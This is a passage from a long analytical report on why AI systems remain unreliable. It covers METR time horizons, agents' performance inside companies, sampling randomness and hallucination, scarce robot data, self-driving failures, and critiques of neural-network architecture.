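METR's time horizons allow a direct comparison between moderate and higher reliability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR estimates how long each software task takes a human expert, usually by paying people to do it, and then has the AI agent attempt the task six times. It fits a curve to the agent's results, on which the probability of success falls as tasks get longer:

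P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls with task length. The same curve crosses 80% at t = h / 4^(1/β), which is the 80% horizon. The ratio between the two horizons therefore depends only on β, and it is close to 1 when success falls sharply.

tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, quotes METR's figures for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. METR published the figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 that December. The last column extends each fitted curve to 99%, which METR does not do.

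| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | 99% horizon implied by the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 | 35 seconds |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 | 29 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 27 minutes | 10.7 | 7 seconds |

The ratio varied across these three models. From o3 to Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon tripled but the 80% horizon grew by only about a third. METR still expects higher reliability levels to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% trends have been very similar over the whole record. Three models are too few to refute that, and METR's estimates shift with its methods. For example, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* puts o3's 50% horizon at about 110 minutes.

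For newer models the ratio is even less certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks that long, and it had often estimated how long they take humans instead of measuring it. In May 2026 METR warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable when measured with the tasks it then used.

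The 80% figures have a different problem, which is that all three horizons in the table fall between 2 and 30 minutes, where human time is a poor guide to whether a model will succeed. METR's curve assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in step with the logarithm of the time it takes people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty for AI hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Outside that range, it rose almost as METR assumed. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

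Errors in the human times matter less to this comparison. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in them could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But an error that multiplied all the times by the same factor would leave the ratio between horizons unchanged, and the estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

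If the ratio held steady, higher reliability would follow after a predictable delay. According to Newsroom America, the doubling time on METR's original plot is four months. At that pace, with GPT-5's ratio of 5.5, agents would reach 80% success on tasks of a given length about ten months after they reached 50%. With Claude Opus 4.5's ratio, the delay would be about 14 months. Beyond 80%, the failure rate on short tasks falls roughly as h^(−β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. At GPT-5's slope, cutting failures tenfold would require a 50% horizon about 17 times longer, or 16 months of growth.

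That calculation relies on the far end of the curve, where there is little data, so the results may be wrong. In the last column of the table, for example, o3 is ahead of GPT-5 at 99%, although it is behind at 50% and 80%. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and because a few broken tasks would distort the result. If one task in 50 were impossible, even a perfect agent could not reach 99%.

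A 50% success rate can also combine two kinds of failure, on tasks the model always fails and on tasks it fails only sometimes. GPT-5 was run six times on each of a set of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to its 50% horizon. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been a coin toss, it would have succeeded all six times on only 1.6% of tasks and failed all six times on another 1.6%. Its results therefore depended largely on the task, and chance decided only some of them. But six successes in six runs are weak evidence of high reliability, because an agent with a 90% chance of success on a task would achieve that 53% of the time.

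### Assignments inside OpenAI and Google

In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google published data on how agents performed in the companies' own research work. The agents' 80% horizons were far shorter than METR's trend would suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that the best models of 1 September would have an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale. Naam puts this at 133 times the central figure in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) and 177 times Google's, which makes the companies' own horizons about 12 minutes and 9 minutes.

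The 26.7 hours is a projection that Naam made by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into METR horizons. It exceeds the 16 hours that METR considered measurable in May. When Naam matched each company's data to the particular models involved, the gaps shrank but were still very large, at 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google.

METR's tasks are easier to do reliably than most office work because they are self-contained and a program can score them. The people METR times are new to the project, whereas a company's staff rely on earlier conversations and familiarity with the code. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it. In its newer tests, models were also weak on tasks that require judgement.

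OpenAI's agents can handle much longer tasks when the required success rate is lower. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that, without human help, they finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of roughly two to four hours, which would be 10 to 20 times the 80% horizon if the two figures describe comparable work. The agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex programming tasks for inference (running a trained model).

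Mixing kinds of task that the agent does well with kinds it does badly flattens the curve of success rate against task length. Short tasks of the kinds it does badly keep the 80% horizon low, while long tasks of the kinds it does well raise the 50% horizon.

Impossible assignments have a similar effect. If 15% of requests lacked a necessary permission or asked for something that could not be done, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% were impossible at every length, there would be no 80% horizon. The short horizons are good evidence that these companies cannot yet hand over most of their work unsupervised. *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also found that some parts of AI research were becoming automated, but that people remained involved and the process as a whole had not sped up significantly. It is less clear how much of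 this is due to inconsistency in the models.

### Chance and weak spots

Some inconsistency comes from randomness in how language models produce text. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, changes each probability p to a value proportional to p^(1/T), so a lower temperature favours the most likely token more strongly.

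Lowering a model's temperature makes its answers more consistent without adding to its knowledge. Suppose a model has two possible answers to a question and gives the right one a probability of 90%. Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises that to 98.8%. But if the right answer has a probability of 40%, the same change lowers it to 31%. At a temperature of zero, the program always picks the most likely token, so it would get the first question right and the second wrong on almost every run. Tiny rounding differences in the hardware can still make runs differ.

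Taking the majority answer from several runs has much the same effect and fails in the same cases. These methods could help a lot on Humanity's First Exam, because the models nearly always found the right answer at least once. They would not help with the one-third of tasks that GPT-5 failed on every run.

Those repeated failures point to systematic weak spots, like the fractions and multiplications that Kim and colleagues found. Weak spots also explain some sensitivity to rewording. If a model often gets 35 × 43 wrong, changing a price from 34 to 35 can make it likely to fail a question it used to answer reliably. To a user who doesn't know about the weak spot, the error looks random because the model got a nearly identical question right.

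Scaling affects the two causes differently. More training usually makes a model more certain of answers it already favours, so chance errors on familiar tasks become rare. A weak spot shrinks only if training reaches it, and if the coverage explanation is right, rare cases take the longest to reach. Developers who know about a weak spot can train on it directly, as KataGo's developer did with ring positions in Go, but ordinary users run into weak spots one at a time and seldom report them.

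### Confident false statements

When a model makes up a date or a court case, it usually states it as firmly as it would a fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech trace such errors to two stages of a model's development. They asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

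The first stage is the initial training on text. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model cannot work it out from other people's birthdays. It has to have seen it. Kalai and colleagues use an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing: the chance that the next item drawn will be new is about equal to the share of items so far that have appeared exactly once. Suppose the training text contains 10,000 statements of birthdays, and 2,000 of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. Then about 20% of further questions from the same source will concern people whose birthday the model has never seen. If it answers them anyway, it will nearly always be wrong. This gives a lower bound:

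error rate ≥ share of facts seen once − small corrections

The corrections cover lucky guesses, the limited sample size and any mismatch between the model's probabilities and the real frequencies. The bound is a form of the coverage explanation, with a quantity that a developer could count in advance. It applies to arbitrary facts but not to arithmetic, where a rule gives the answer to cases the model has never seen. It also does not apply if the model can decline to answer or look the fact up.

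The second stage should teach models to decline, but the usual scoring discourages it. Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know." A model with a 25% chance of being right gains a quarter of a point on average by guessing. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, so guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than 75% sure.

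Figures that OpenAI published with the paper show how much this choice matters. They come from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older model, o4-mini, was slightly more accurate, but the newer model made about a third as many false statements. If each wrong answer lost one point, o4-mini would score −51 per hundred questions and the newer model −4. This improvement came mostly from a change in which questions the model attempts, which developers can train for without a larger model.

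Benchmark scoring rules may explain less of the guessing than the paper suggests, because developers can choose their own training rewards regardless of how public benchmarks score answers. To avoid guessing, a model also has to recognize what it doesn't know, and the mixed results on discrimination in Rabanser and colleagues' tests suggest that agents still do this unevenly. Repeating a question can expose guesses like the three birthdays, but it won't expose a false belief that the model holds on every run.

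In a long answer, one false statement can lead to others. Muru Zhang and colleagues called this snowballing in 2023. Asked whether 9,677 is prime, GPT-4 wrongly answered no in its first word, then justified the answer by claiming that 9,677 was 13 × 745. Asked separately whether 9,677 is divisible by 13, it correctly answered no. When the researchers presented such false claims on their own, GPT-4 identified 87% of its own as wrong, and the older ChatGPT model identified 67% of its own.

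Telling the models to reason step by step before answering prevented many of these errors, because they no longer had to commit to an answer first. Developers have since trained their strongest models to reason this way by default. This is consistent with Sinha and colleagues' finding that earlier mistakes in a running total did not throw off reasoning models. Errors are harder to prevent in a factual report of several pages, because each paragraph depends on claims the model has already made. Checking each claim in a fresh conversation removes the pressure to agree with those earlier claims, but it misses errors that the model would repeat there.

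## Scarce data from robots and vehicles

Language models and image classifiers could train on the web, which by 2019 held trillions of words and billions of pictures. There was no comparable source of embodied data, meaning recordings of physical action and its consequences, such as robot movements, forces and driving. A video of someone folding a towel shows where the hands went, but not how hard the fingers pressed or which motor commands would make a robot do the same. Most embodied data had to come from machines that were slow, expensive and few.

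According to the scarcity explanation, robots lagged because they had so little of this data, and they will catch up as companies collect more. This is a version of the coverage explanation, but it predicts a different pattern of failure. Web text covered common cases densely, so language models could do well on average and still fail on rare ones. Robot data was too scarce to cover even common cases, so a robot could fail to pick up an ordinary cup in an ordinary kitchen.

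### Moravec's paradox

The contrast between reasoning and movement is older than deep learning. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but could hardly match a one-year-old at perception and movement. He thought evolution was the reason. Sight and movement have evolved in animals over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent and may seem difficult only because people are not very good at it.

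Scarce data is another reason. People write down what they find hard to learn, so there are many textbooks on algebra and hardly any on how to hold a cup. If robots only lack examples, a set of recordings as large as the web should be enough, but if movement is also harder to learn than language, they may need far more examples than language models did.

### A gap of 100,000 years

Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, measured the shortage in human time, estimating that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large model. A rough calculation for Llama 3 gives a similar figure. Meta trained the models on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which would take about 90,000 years to read at 240 words a minute without a break.

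The largest set of robot recordings Goldberg knew of contained about one year of data. People had made it by teleoperation, steering robots by remote control through the same task over and over. Many robots worked in parallel, so collecting the data took less than a year. At the same pace, collecting as much data as a chatbot is trained on would take about 100,000 years.

The pace of data collection will probably increase. If the amount collected doubled every year, the total would pass 100,000 years in about 17 years, and if it grew tenfold every year, in about six. About ten weeks after Goldberg's article appeared, the robotics company Generalist AI announced a model trained on 270,000 hours (31 years) of recordings and said it was adding 10,000 hours a week. Its dataset reduced the gap from a factor of 100,000 to about 3,000.

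Reading time is also a doubtful measure of how much data a robot needs. A minute of video with the position of every motor contains different information from a minute of reading, and a robot that starts from a language model doesn't have to learn from robot data what a cup is for. Goldberg's figure shows that little embodied data existed in 2025, but it doesn't establish how much would be enough.

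### Touch and force

More recordings won't help if they leave out what matters, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in September 2025 in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. Brooks, whose companies have built robots from the Roomba vacuum cleaner to warehouse carts, points out that speech recognition, image recognition and language models all learned from signals that engineers already knew how to capture. Telephone companies had worked out which parts of a sound a listener needs, cameras preserve what a viewer needs, and writing preserves words for later readers. No comparable technology records, transmits or replays touch.

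Human hands rely heavily on touch. They have about 17,000 sensors for light pressure, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks describes a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. When her fingertips are numb, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long. The companies Figure and Tesla nevertheless planned to teach their humanoid robots mainly from video of people at work, which Brooks considers the wrong data.

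But the woman did light the match, slowly and clumsily, using sight and the sense of force in her muscles. The demonstration therefore suggests that robots without touch will be slow and unreliable at delicate work, which is a weaker claim than Brooks's.

Brooks had cited his colleague Benjie Holson's list of household challenges as examples of what robots could not do. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that Holson thought home robots were 15 years away, and that robots beat the test within months. But a robot needs only one good run to win such a challenge, so winning is weak evidence of how often it would succeed in a home.

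### Variety counts for more than repetition

In 2024 Fanqi Lin and colleagues at Tsinghua University measured how robot manipulation improves with data. They collected more than 40,000 demonstrations of tasks such as pouring water and putting a computer mouse in its place. They varied the number of rooms and objects in the training set, then tested the models on real robots in new rooms with new objects. Performance rose roughly as a power law in the number of rooms and objects, but more demonstrations with the same object in the same room soon stopped helping.

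With this knowledge, four people collected data for two tasks in one afternoon, and the resulting models succeeded about 90% of the time in places the robot had never seen. This matches the experiments on CLIP, where the source of the pictures mattered more than their number. The tasks were simple, though, and each had its own model.

Physical Intelligence, another robotics company, found something similar in 2025 with a model that tidies kitchens and bedrooms. Its training data included about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in about 100 places. In unfamiliar homes, the model did about as well as a version trained in those homes. Only 2.4% of the examples in its first stage of training came from mobile robots doing housework. The rest came from other robots and the web, so most of what the model learned did not depend on the scarcest kind of data.

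### Substitutes for robot data

Using web data this way became common after July 2023, when Google announced RT-2. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, compares RT-2's importance for robotics to GPT-3's for language. RT-2 was an early vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Google started with a model already trained on web text and pictures, then trained it on the robot recordings used to train an earlier model, RT-1. In situations those recordings did not cover, the success rate rose from 32% with RT-1 to 62% with RT-2. RT-2 was also far larger than RT-1, so the web data may not explain all of the improvement.

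Simulation can supply almost unlimited practice, but its value depends on the skill. Goldberg considers it good enough for flying, walking and even backflips. It works poorly for handling objects, because grip depends on friction and tiny deformations that nobody can measure or model accurately, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. OpenAI's 2019 robot hand solved the most thoroughly scrambled Rubik's Cubes only 20% of the time despite the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated practice, so its failures were evidently not due to too little practice.

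Video of people is also plentiful, with about 35,000 years of it on YouTube by Goldberg's count. But software cannot yet recover finger movements from two-dimensional video precisely enough for robots to learn from them reliably. Robots can learn from video which steps a task involves and in what order, but much less about what happens when a hand touches an object.

These substitutes also reduce how much new data each robot needs. Parada (2026) reports in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that one of Google DeepMind's models can adapt to a new two-armed robot with a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples.

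### From light bulbs to car parts

Google DeepMind's 2026 results show that robot skills are still uneven. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* collects figures for the July model, and 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives some figures for its November successor, Gemini Robotics 2.5.

| Task | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Picking objects up from a shelf | July | 76.3% |
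| Picking objects up from the floor | July | 45.7% |
| Unscrewing a light bulb | July | 92% |
| Screwing a light bulb in | July | 36% |
| Closing a toolbox lid | November | 93% (earlier model: 0%) |
| Taking down a hanging cup and setting it on a table | November | 75% (earlier model: 29%) |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan | November | 52% (earlier model: 0%) |
| Sorting car parts at Mercedes-Benz plants | November | 96% |

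The light bulb results fit Brooks's argument well. Both tasks use the same hand and the same bulb, but screwing a bulb in requires lining up the threads, which people do largely by feel. Nobody has tested whether a sense of touch would close the gap. The November gains are large, but the figures don't separate the effect of more data from that of a better model or longer training.

The car-parts result comes from working production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot picked loose metal brackets out of a bin and placed them in the right containers. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) calls the project a proof of concept. According to 宋's *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (2026), the head of Apptronik, which makes the robot, credited much of the improvement to a few weeks of extra training and said performance dropped only slightly on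 the real line.

Google did not disclose the number of trials, how long they took or how fast the line ran. If there were 100 trials, 96 successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 90% to 99%. Even at exactly 96%, the robot fails on average once in 25 attempts, so someone has to stand by.

Package sorting shows what much more data can do for a narrow task. Machines from Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, have sorted over 100 million packages and recorded 22 years of robot data in four years, or about 520 packages an hour per machine. Each machine still drops a package a few times an hour, so if "a few" means three, about 0.6% of packages are dropped. That is roughly a seventh of the Mercedes failure rate, although the tasks differ and Ambi also relies on conventional engineering, such as explicit calculations of how an arm should move.

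### Language models at the controls

In autumn 2026, general-purpose models not built primarily for robotics became surprisingly good at it. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, an OpenAI employee connected the model to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, calls the result after five attempts astonishingly good.

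In a more systematic test, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave language models control of a simulated humanoid for ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised every task five times and kept only the notes and code it had written. It was then tested on ten new scenes per task, with different rooms and lighting. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes.

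*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, combines results from many robot benchmarks. On the five benchmarks Playground has followed longest, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% over a year, then to 43% in the three months to November. Language models took the top two places in the overall ranking, ahead of every system designed for robots. Most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

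This counts against the idea that scarce embodied data is the only bottleneck, since the models with the most of it should then lead. Part of what robots lacked was apparently an understanding of scenes, instructions and space, which a model can acquire from text, pictures and code. However, the companies don't publish their training data, so it may include some robot recordings or simulated physical tasks.

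新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that in a simulated contest from October, four leading language models far outscored dedicated robot systems at following instructions and understanding space. But all four lost to a dedicated system at opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves. In one task, a model recognized a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly, and it succeeded once the instructions mentioned the handles. When the testers stopped telling GPT-6 Astra how far its movements had missed their targets, its average time per task rose from 32.5 to 58 minutes. The models could plan the tasks but needed many corrections to carry them out, as one would expect if web data had taught them to plan but embodied data was still too scarce to teach them how to handle objects.

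### Driving, where data became plentiful

Driving is a natural test of the scarcity explanation because driving data is plentiful. A car with cameras can record the driver's view along with the steering and pedal movements, so ordinary driving produces the paired images and actions that robot makers have to collect through staged demonstrations. Driving also avoids the problem of touch, since the driver aims not to hit anything.

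If scarce data was the main obstacle, plentiful data should have produced good average driving, and it has. By September 2025, the taxis of Waymo, a sister company of Google, had covered 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo counted about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. The company made this comparison itself, and the miles were mostly on city streets in mild climates. They are also too few to show whether the cars cause fewer deaths. Americans die in crashes about once per 80 million miles, so by the rule of three, showing convincingly that the cars cause fewer deaths would take about 240 million miles without one.

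Waymo has also shown that scaling laws apply to driving. In 2025 its researchers trained models of increasing size on up to 500,000 hours of recordings to predict how road users would move and to plan the car's own path. Errors fell as a power law in computation. Larger models also drove better in simulations where their actions affected what happened next. To get the most from extra computation, the model had to grow about one and a half times as fast as the dataset. As with language, these curves describe averages, so they do not show how quickly crashes become rarer.

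### What the engineering contributed

Waymo did not rely on scaling alone. Several of its choices make the problem easier in ways that more training data would not:

- Its newest cars carry 13 cameras, six radars and four lidars, which measure distance with laser pulses. If a camera and a lidar each missed one pedestrian in 1,000 and their errors were unrelated, both would miss only one in a million. In heavy rain both do worse at once, so the real benefit is smaller.
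- Detailed maps tell the car in advance where to expect lanes, kerbs and signals.
- Service areas exclude many of the places and conditions that the cars handle badly.
- Staff answer questions from cars that are unsure what to do, which turns some possible errors into delays.

Tesla took nearly the opposite approach. Its cars rely on cameras without lidar, and by the end of 2025 its customers had driven more than six billion miles with its supervised driving software, almost 50 times Waymo's driverless distance. Yet Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, did not consider Tesla's taxi service operational in the sense that Waymo's was. If data alone made cars reliable, Tesla should have been well ahead. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data, however, because Tesla's cars also have cheaper computers and a driver who steps in before many mistakes can have their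 full effect.

Engineering was not sufficient either. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, also used lidar, maps, restricted areas and remote staff. In 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit. General Motors suspended the service and closed it the following year. Goldberg, relying on hearsay, attributes Waymo's success to combining learned models with conventional engineering. Outsiders cannot tell how much each component contributed, because Waymo has never published crash rates with one removed.

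### Why the last failures remain

Scarce data explains why machines fail at ordinary tasks, as robots still do with light bulbs and dustpans, but not why self-driving cars still fail in unusual events despite decades of recorded driving.

One such event was the power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when stationary Waymo cars blocked junctions where the traffic lights had gone out. Waymo said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Waymo had introduced these confirmation requests when its fleet was small.

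Remote help works well for rare events only if they happen at different times. Suppose each of 1,000 cars requests help once a day and each answer takes 30 seconds. That is a little over eight hours of work a day, which one person could almost handle. But if all 1,000 requests arrive together, 50 people need ten minutes to answer them, and by then the waiting cars have blocked the streets, so the service as a whole has failed without any car making a dangerous decision.

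Collecting examples of a known problem doesn't always fix it quickly. In autumn 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, counted at least 19 times that Waymo cars illegally passed a stopped school bus. Some of these violations happened after Waymo had updated its software to prevent them, and in December the company recalled the software in about 3,000 cars. Stopped school buses are familiar and easy to stage for training. But a car has to stop for every one, and it meets them on a tiny share of its miles, in many combinations of road layout, traffic and light.

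## Features missing from the architecture

The last of the four explanations is that neural networks lack a part needed to learn a rule once and apply it in new situations, and that more examples cannot supply it. A network's architecture is the arrangement of its parts: how many layers of calculation it has, what each layer can read, and which weights it uses more than once. A learner driver who is told once to stop for a school bus with flashing lights can apply the rule to any bus on any road. Waymo's cars broke that rule at least 19 times in Austin, despite years of recorded driving. If a necessary part is missing, scaling should reduce errors on familiar cases but do little for unfamiliar ones.

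### The critics' case

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) compared people with DQN, a DeepMind network that had learned dozens of video games. In Frostbite, one of these games, the player builds an igloo while jumping between ice floes. DQN practised for 924 hours, almost 500 times as long as a professional player, and scored less than a tenth as much. Later versions came close to the professional's score but still needed far more practice. Two of the researchers matched the professional's score after watching two minutes of video and playing for at most 20 minutes. People can also switch to a new goal straight away, such as getting the lowest possible score, whereas DQN would need retraining.

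Lake and colleagues attributed people's speed to several abilities: an intuitive grasp of physics and other people's goals, causal models of how things work, recombining known parts, learning how to learn, and planning. A reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair because a person starts with years of experience and DQN started with none. Lake and colleagues replied that this difference was their point. They left open whether engineers had to build these abilities in or networks could learn them, so a model that learned them from web text would not prove the paper wrong.

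Gary Marcus made more specific claims. Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, listed ten problems with the deep learning of the time:

1. It needs a great deal of data.
2. It transfers poorly to changed situations.
3. It has no natural way to handle hierarchy, such as clauses within clauses.
4. It struggles with open-ended inference.
5. People cannot easily see how it reaches its answers.
6. It makes little use of existing knowledge.
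7. It cannot inherently tell causes from correlations.
8. It presumes a largely stable world.
9. Its answers are often right, but nobody can fully trust them.
10. Engineers find it hard to build dependable systems with it.

Marcus traced many of these to one weakness, which he had demonstrated in 1997. He trained small networks to return the same binary number they received, using only even numbers. The networks then returned some new even numbers correctly but failed on every odd one. Given 15 (1111 in binary), for example, a network returned 14 (1110), copying every digit except the last.

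The error arises because each training step changes a weight in proportion to the input it carries. The training numbers were all even, so their last binary digit was always 0. The weights leading from that digit therefore never changed, while the last output learned to stay at 0. Extra neurons and layers did not help. A person would see the rule "output = input", in which the input is a variable that can stand for any number.

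Whether a data set is sufficient also depends on the architecture, which determines how far a network generalizes from each example. The training data in this experiment never included a 1 in the last place, but a network that used the same weights for every digit would have learned from the other digits how to copy the last one. Marcus noted that convolution solves a similar problem by applying the same weights all over an image, which lets a network recognize an object wherever it appears.

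In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that high scores are misleading because developers can give a system skill at almost any task with enough data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets.

Between them, the critics named four main parts that networks lacked.

| Missing part | What it would do | Who called for it |
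|---|---|---|
| Rules over variables | Apply a rule to anything that fits it, however unfamiliar | Marcus |
| Causal models | Predict what would happen if something were different | Lake and colleagues, Marcus |
| Memory that keeps learning | Add new skills without overwriting old ones | Parisi and colleagues |
| Search | Try out possible solutions and keep those that work | Chollet, Lake and colleagues |

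### "Jump twice"

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) tested whether networks learn rules over variables. In their test, SCAN, a network translates commands in simplified English into actions. For instance, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. Thirteen words and a small grammar produce 20,910 commands. The networks were recurrent, then the usual design for language, and read and wrote one word at a time.

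| Commands in the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands needing more actions than any in training | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left," after training on "turn left" alone | 90.3% |
| Combinations with "jump," after training on "jump" alone | 1.2% |

In the last test, the networks had learned "walk," "walk twice" and "jump," but could not carry out "jump twice." Anyone who knows that "x twice" means doing x two times needs no further examples. The networks probably did better with "turn left" because the turning action also occurs in commands such as "walk left." Even there the errors were strange, with one network able to follow "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left."

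Lake and Baroni concluded that networks could not extract systematic rules, but their results also suggest that the coverage of the training data mattered. When they added eight combinations with "jump" to the training set, accuracy on the other combinations rose to 38.3%. With 32 added, it reached 88.4%.

Other researchers questioned what SCAN measured. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that it does not necessarily test strong generalization. According to *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020), about 80% of the test on longer sequences uses a pattern missing from training. For example, "walk around left thrice" takes 24 actions by itself, and the training set stopped at 22. The review *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) adds that we should expect a learner with no built-in bias to fail the "jump" test, since nothing in the data shows that "jump" behaves like "walk." This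 partly supports critics of the architecture, because people evidently do have such a bias.

By 2020 the evidence was mixed. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reported that a recurrent network with a new design did substantially better on SCAN. Convolutional networks also improved on the earlier results, but *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) notes that their errors were unsystematic, so they had not fully learned any of the rules. *-CFQ* (2020) used a larger test of the same kind and found that more data kept helping, but new combinations stayed hard at every training size.

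### Three ways to pass the test

Prompting was enough to solve the test on longer sequences. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) showed a version of GPT-3 how to split a long command into short ones and translate each piece. The model got 99.7% of the commands right without any change to its weights. When the prompt showed how to reason through translations but not how to split commands, it got 16.2%.

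The model had considerable help from people, who had worked out how to split the commands and provided examples covering the meaning of every word. It also wrote its answers in Python shorthand, such as "LOOK" * 2, which a separate script expanded. In one of its 13 errors, it had to repeat something four times, three times over, and wrote 9 instead of 12. But the network mattered too, since two other OpenAI models scored only 76.0% and 60.7% with the same method.

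*Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) solved the "jump" test by changing how a standard transformer was trained. The words kept changing meaning during training, so the network couldn't rely on memorized meanings and had to work out each one from a few examples, then apply it in new combinations. Its error rate on SCAN's tests with new words fell below 1%. The method did not target new sentence structures.

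The same paper tested 25 people on an invented language. They followed its rules in 80.7% of their answers, and in 72.5% when the answer had to be longer than any example. People are therefore much more systematic than the networks of 2017, but they don't apply rules perfectly.

The third way was scale. *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) used plain networks without the attention mechanism of transformers. Each task combined a few modules from a fixed set. Choosing six out of 32, for example, gives 906,192 combinations. Networks that were large enough and were trained on enough combinations could handle the rest, and the number needed for training grew much more slowly than the total. The paper also proves that the number of neurons such a network needs grows only in proportion to the number of modules.

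This held only when every module appeared in training and no group of modules appeared only in isolation from the others. SCAN's "jump" test breaks the second condition because "jump" never appears with another word in training.

Variety also mattered for pictures. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained networks to recognize pairs of properties, such as a colour and a shape. More pictures of the same pairs did not help with new pairs, but a wider range of pairs did. Switching to a transformer did not improve the results. They also proved that if a network represents a red square as the sum of a "red" part and a "square" part, seeing each property value in two pairs is enough to learn all the other pairs. With ten colours and ten shapes, that is 20 pairs out of 100. CLIP and other large pretrained models did better than chance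 on new pairs but were far from perfect.

These results refute the claim that standard networks cannot combine known parts in new ways. The critics were right that networks did not learn to do this from the data they had, but more varied training was one remedy, and it did not require a new architecture.

### The ARC puzzles

Chollet designed a harder test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), on which practice was supposed to help little. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver must work out the change and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, a diagonal line bounces off a red obstacle. The puzzles require only basic ideas about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. Each has its own rule, and Chollet kept 200 of the 1,000 puzzles secret so that developers could not prepare for them.

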